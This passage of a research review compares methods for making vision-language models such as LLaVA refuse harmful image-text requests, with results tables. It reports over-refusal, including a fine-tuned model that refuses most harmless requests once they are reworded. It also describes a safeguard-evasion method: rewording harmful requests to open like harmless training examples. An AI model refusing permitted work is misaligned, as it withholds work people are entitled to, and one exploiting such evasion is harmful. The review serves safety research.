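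The model's ordinary abilities hardly suffered. It scored 71.7% on science questions, compared with 67.9% for LLaVA-1.5 trained on the same data with the same language model, and 66.3% on a broad test of image understanding, compared with 66.5%. Hallucination scores differed by at most 0.3 points. None of these tests measures wrongful refusals, and the paper's examples include refusals to describe a man with a glass of beer and a hand holding a cigarette, so part of the 21.2% may be over-caution.

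It is also uncertain how much the captions' meaning contributes. In shorter training runs, refusals fell only from 18.6% to 17.0% when the researchers corrupted a fifth of the captions. A proper control would have required corrupting all of them, so that the captions carried no information. The collection of texts used for retrieval also included 5,000 harmful ones written for the purpose. If the system retrieves a harmful text for a harmful picture, the model can refuse the text without understanding the picture. Xu and colleagues report that even without retrieved text, their model was safer than LLaVA-1.5, so retrieval can't explain the whole gain.

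### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The study later appeared under the title *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*. Unlearning here means training a model to make certain outputs less likely. The researchers took finished LLaVA models, kept the image encoder and the connecting network fixed, and trained only the language model, with no images. In simplified form, the loss is

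$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refuse}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{org}}\,\|\,p\big).$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the usual loss for predicting a harmful answer. It has a minus sign, so training lowers that answer's probability. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the loss for predicting a refusal. The last term, computed on harmless questions, keeps the model's predictions $p$ close to the original ones. If the next word of a harmful answer has a probability of 50%, $L_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.69. Lowering the probability to 5% raises $L_{\text{harm}}$ to 3.00, which lowers the total loss by 1.15.

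For comparison, the researchers also tried unlearning on FigStep, a dataset of harmful requests written out as images. A third approach was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, using either FigStep or JailbreakV, a more varied collection of harmful requests with images. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic classifier judged harmful on two image-text tests.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.5, miniJailbreakV | LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces | LLaVA-1.6, miniJailbreakV |
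|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | 54.9% | 40.7% |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 28.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Refusals, FigStep | 61.1% | 38.2% | 53.3% | 39.2% |
| Refusals, JailbreakV | 7.9% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Text-only unlearning worked best in every column. Three volunteers who didn't know which model had written which answer confirmed the main result. They judged 92.0% of the original LLaVA-1.5's answers on Jailbreak in Pieces harmful, compared with 7.7% after text-only unlearning. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions barely changed, from 68.2% to 68.5%. On text questions, a model that predicts people's preferences lowered its rating of LLaVA-1.5's answers from 0.49 to 0.31, but its rating of LLaVA-1.6's answers changed little.

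Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that training on images as well as text adds no benefit and takes about six times as long. The difference in time is clear, at about 14 hours compared with 2.2 for text alone. The evidence on benefit is weaker, because they compared varied harmful texts with the narrow set of pictures in FigStep. Ordinary fine-tuning worked much better when they replaced FigStep with the more varied JailbreakV. They did not try unlearning on JailbreakV, which would have tested the value of images more fairly. They themselves say that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether it includes images.

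### How both results can be true

Both studies tested the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies differ much more in what they counted as failure. Xu and colleagues asked models to describe pictures, while Chakraborty and colleagues mostly asked for harmful help. Unlearning makes a model less likely to give harmful instructions, whatever the input, but there is no reason to expect it to suppress a description of a cigarette.

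Both teams also tested the original LLaVA-1.5 on FigStep, and their measures gave very different results. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the model responded safely 0.6% of the time. The volunteers in the other study found no harm in about 46% of its answers.

The timing of the safety training may matter as well. Xu and colleagues measured refusals that came from training before the model learned to handle images. Later training on ordinary pictures could have taught the model to answer questions about images whether or not they were harmful. Chakraborty and colleagues unlearned harmful answers after that stage, so no later training could weaken the effect. This difference in order may help explain why extra safety training in text, applied before image training, produced a refusal rate of only 7.8% in Xu and colleagues' test. They don't report how often that model refused harmful text, so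 it may have had less refusal behavior to transfer to images than they assume.

The wording of a request can also reveal its purpose. Asking how to smuggle the objects in a picture past security is suspicious whatever the objects are. Refusing such a request is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model understood the picture. Running the same requests with harmless pictures would show whether the model refuses because of the wording or the picture, much as the question-only network did for visual question answering.

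Xu and colleagues report beating textual unlearning, with 21.2% against 13.5%. However, they name the version that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on FigStep images, and in the original study that version did much worse than text-only unlearning. So the comparison doesn't show which text-based method is better. Showing that would require testing both on the same harmful requests, and on harmless requests about similar pictures.

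### When safety training teaches a shortcut

One alternative to relying on text is to train on harmful images paired with refusals. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that this can teach a model to react to a request's wording instead of its harm. In VLGuard, a widely used training set of images with harmful and harmless requests, over 80% of the harmless requests began with the same word, and another word occurred only in harmful ones. A model could therefore fit much of the training data by using how a request starts, just as a bird classifier can by using the background.

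To test this, the researchers reworded requests so that harmful ones began like the harmless ones in the training set, and harmless ones began like the harmful ones. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. NPO and RMU are two unlearning methods.

| | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, one rewording | Harmful answers, three rewordings | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Harmless requests refused, one rewording |
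|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.2% | 24.7% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Fine-tuning seemed to work almost perfectly until requests began with a misleading word, which raised the failure rate to 55.0%. The increase slightly exaggerates the effect of the wording, because a request with three rewordings counts as a failure if any one of them gets a harmful answer. But other paraphrases, without the misleading opening word, had little effect on the fine-tuned model. This control shows that the opening word mattered, not just the extra attempts.

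Calling the safety a mirage is somewhat exaggerated, because after one rewording the fine-tuned model still gave harmful answers only a third as often as the model without safety training. The results on harmless requests are a stronger criticism. The fine-tuned model refused nearly all of them, a problem the model without safety training did not have. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions did not reveal this problem, since it only fell from 78.5% before fine-tuning to 78.2% after.

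A standard automated attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request, also failed to expose the weakness. It raised the fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers to only 5.5%.

Unlearning avoids the shortcut by not using refusals as labels for harmful requests. RMU, for example, trains the model to turn harmful inputs into noise. If $M(x)$ is the hidden state for a harmful input, $v$ a random vector and $c$ a constant, the loss is

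$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \|M(x)-c\,v\|^2.$$

Another loss term preserves the model's behaviour on harmless examples. With this training, the model rarely refuses harmful requests and mostly gives irrelevant answers. On the original wording, 94.0% of its responses were irrelevant and 4.8% were refusals, compared with 46.4% and 51.1% with NPO.

This complicates the comparison, because Chen and colleagues measured over-caution by counting refusals. That count misses irrelevant replies to harmless requests, though they are just as useless. RMU lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions by only 1.5 points, so the model can't be replying irrelevantly to everything. But those questions don't resemble the harmless requests in VLGuard, which the model is more likely to confuse with harmful ones. Scoring the usefulness of its answers to the VLGuard requests would show whether it replies irrelevantly to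 them.

### Tests on newer models

The gap between text and images persists in more recent models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten of them, including natively multimodal models, which learn from images and text together instead of having an image encoder added later. Refusals of harmful text depended mainly on about 88 neurons, or 0.01% of the total, and these neurons also mattered for kinds of text outside the original test. For images, the same search confirmed between zero and nine neurons. Effects on visual safety were spread over at least 50 directions in the hidden states, compared with about five for text.

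The search found no compact switch for images like the one for text, though images may still be able to trigger a refusal. This result makes it less likely that strengthening the text switch will be enough. The paper recommends safety training that acts directly on the representations of images.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the mechanisms for refusing harmful text can still be useful if something else activates them. The study tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which reliably refused explicit harmful text but often answered risky combinations of image and text. It extracted directions in the hidden states associated with refusals of text, then added them while the model processed the risky combinations it had failed to refuse. This substantially increased the tendency to refuse, and the increase was larger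 than for harmless inputs. The experiment resembles Xu and colleagues' test with added captions, but the comparison with harmless inputs makes it more convincing.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal directions computed from text alone work on images. Adding them made models refuse more unsafe inputs. But the directions did not separate unsafe pictures from safe ones well, because the hidden states of images lie towards the refusal side whatever the picture shows. Suppose the dividing line for text is around zero, and a harmful picture scores 3.4 along the refusal direction while a harmless one scores 3.0. Both are then on the refusal side. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the average score for images, which is 3.2 in this example. The harmful picture then scores 0.2 and the harmless one −0.2, so they fall on opposite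 sides of the line.

In this simplified case, the correction needs images but no labels for harm. Adding the refusal direction too strongly makes models refuse safe images or become less useful. A strong setting even made Gemma 3 less safe. Both methods change the model's hidden states while it is in use, so they work around the missing link between images and refusals without training the model to form it.
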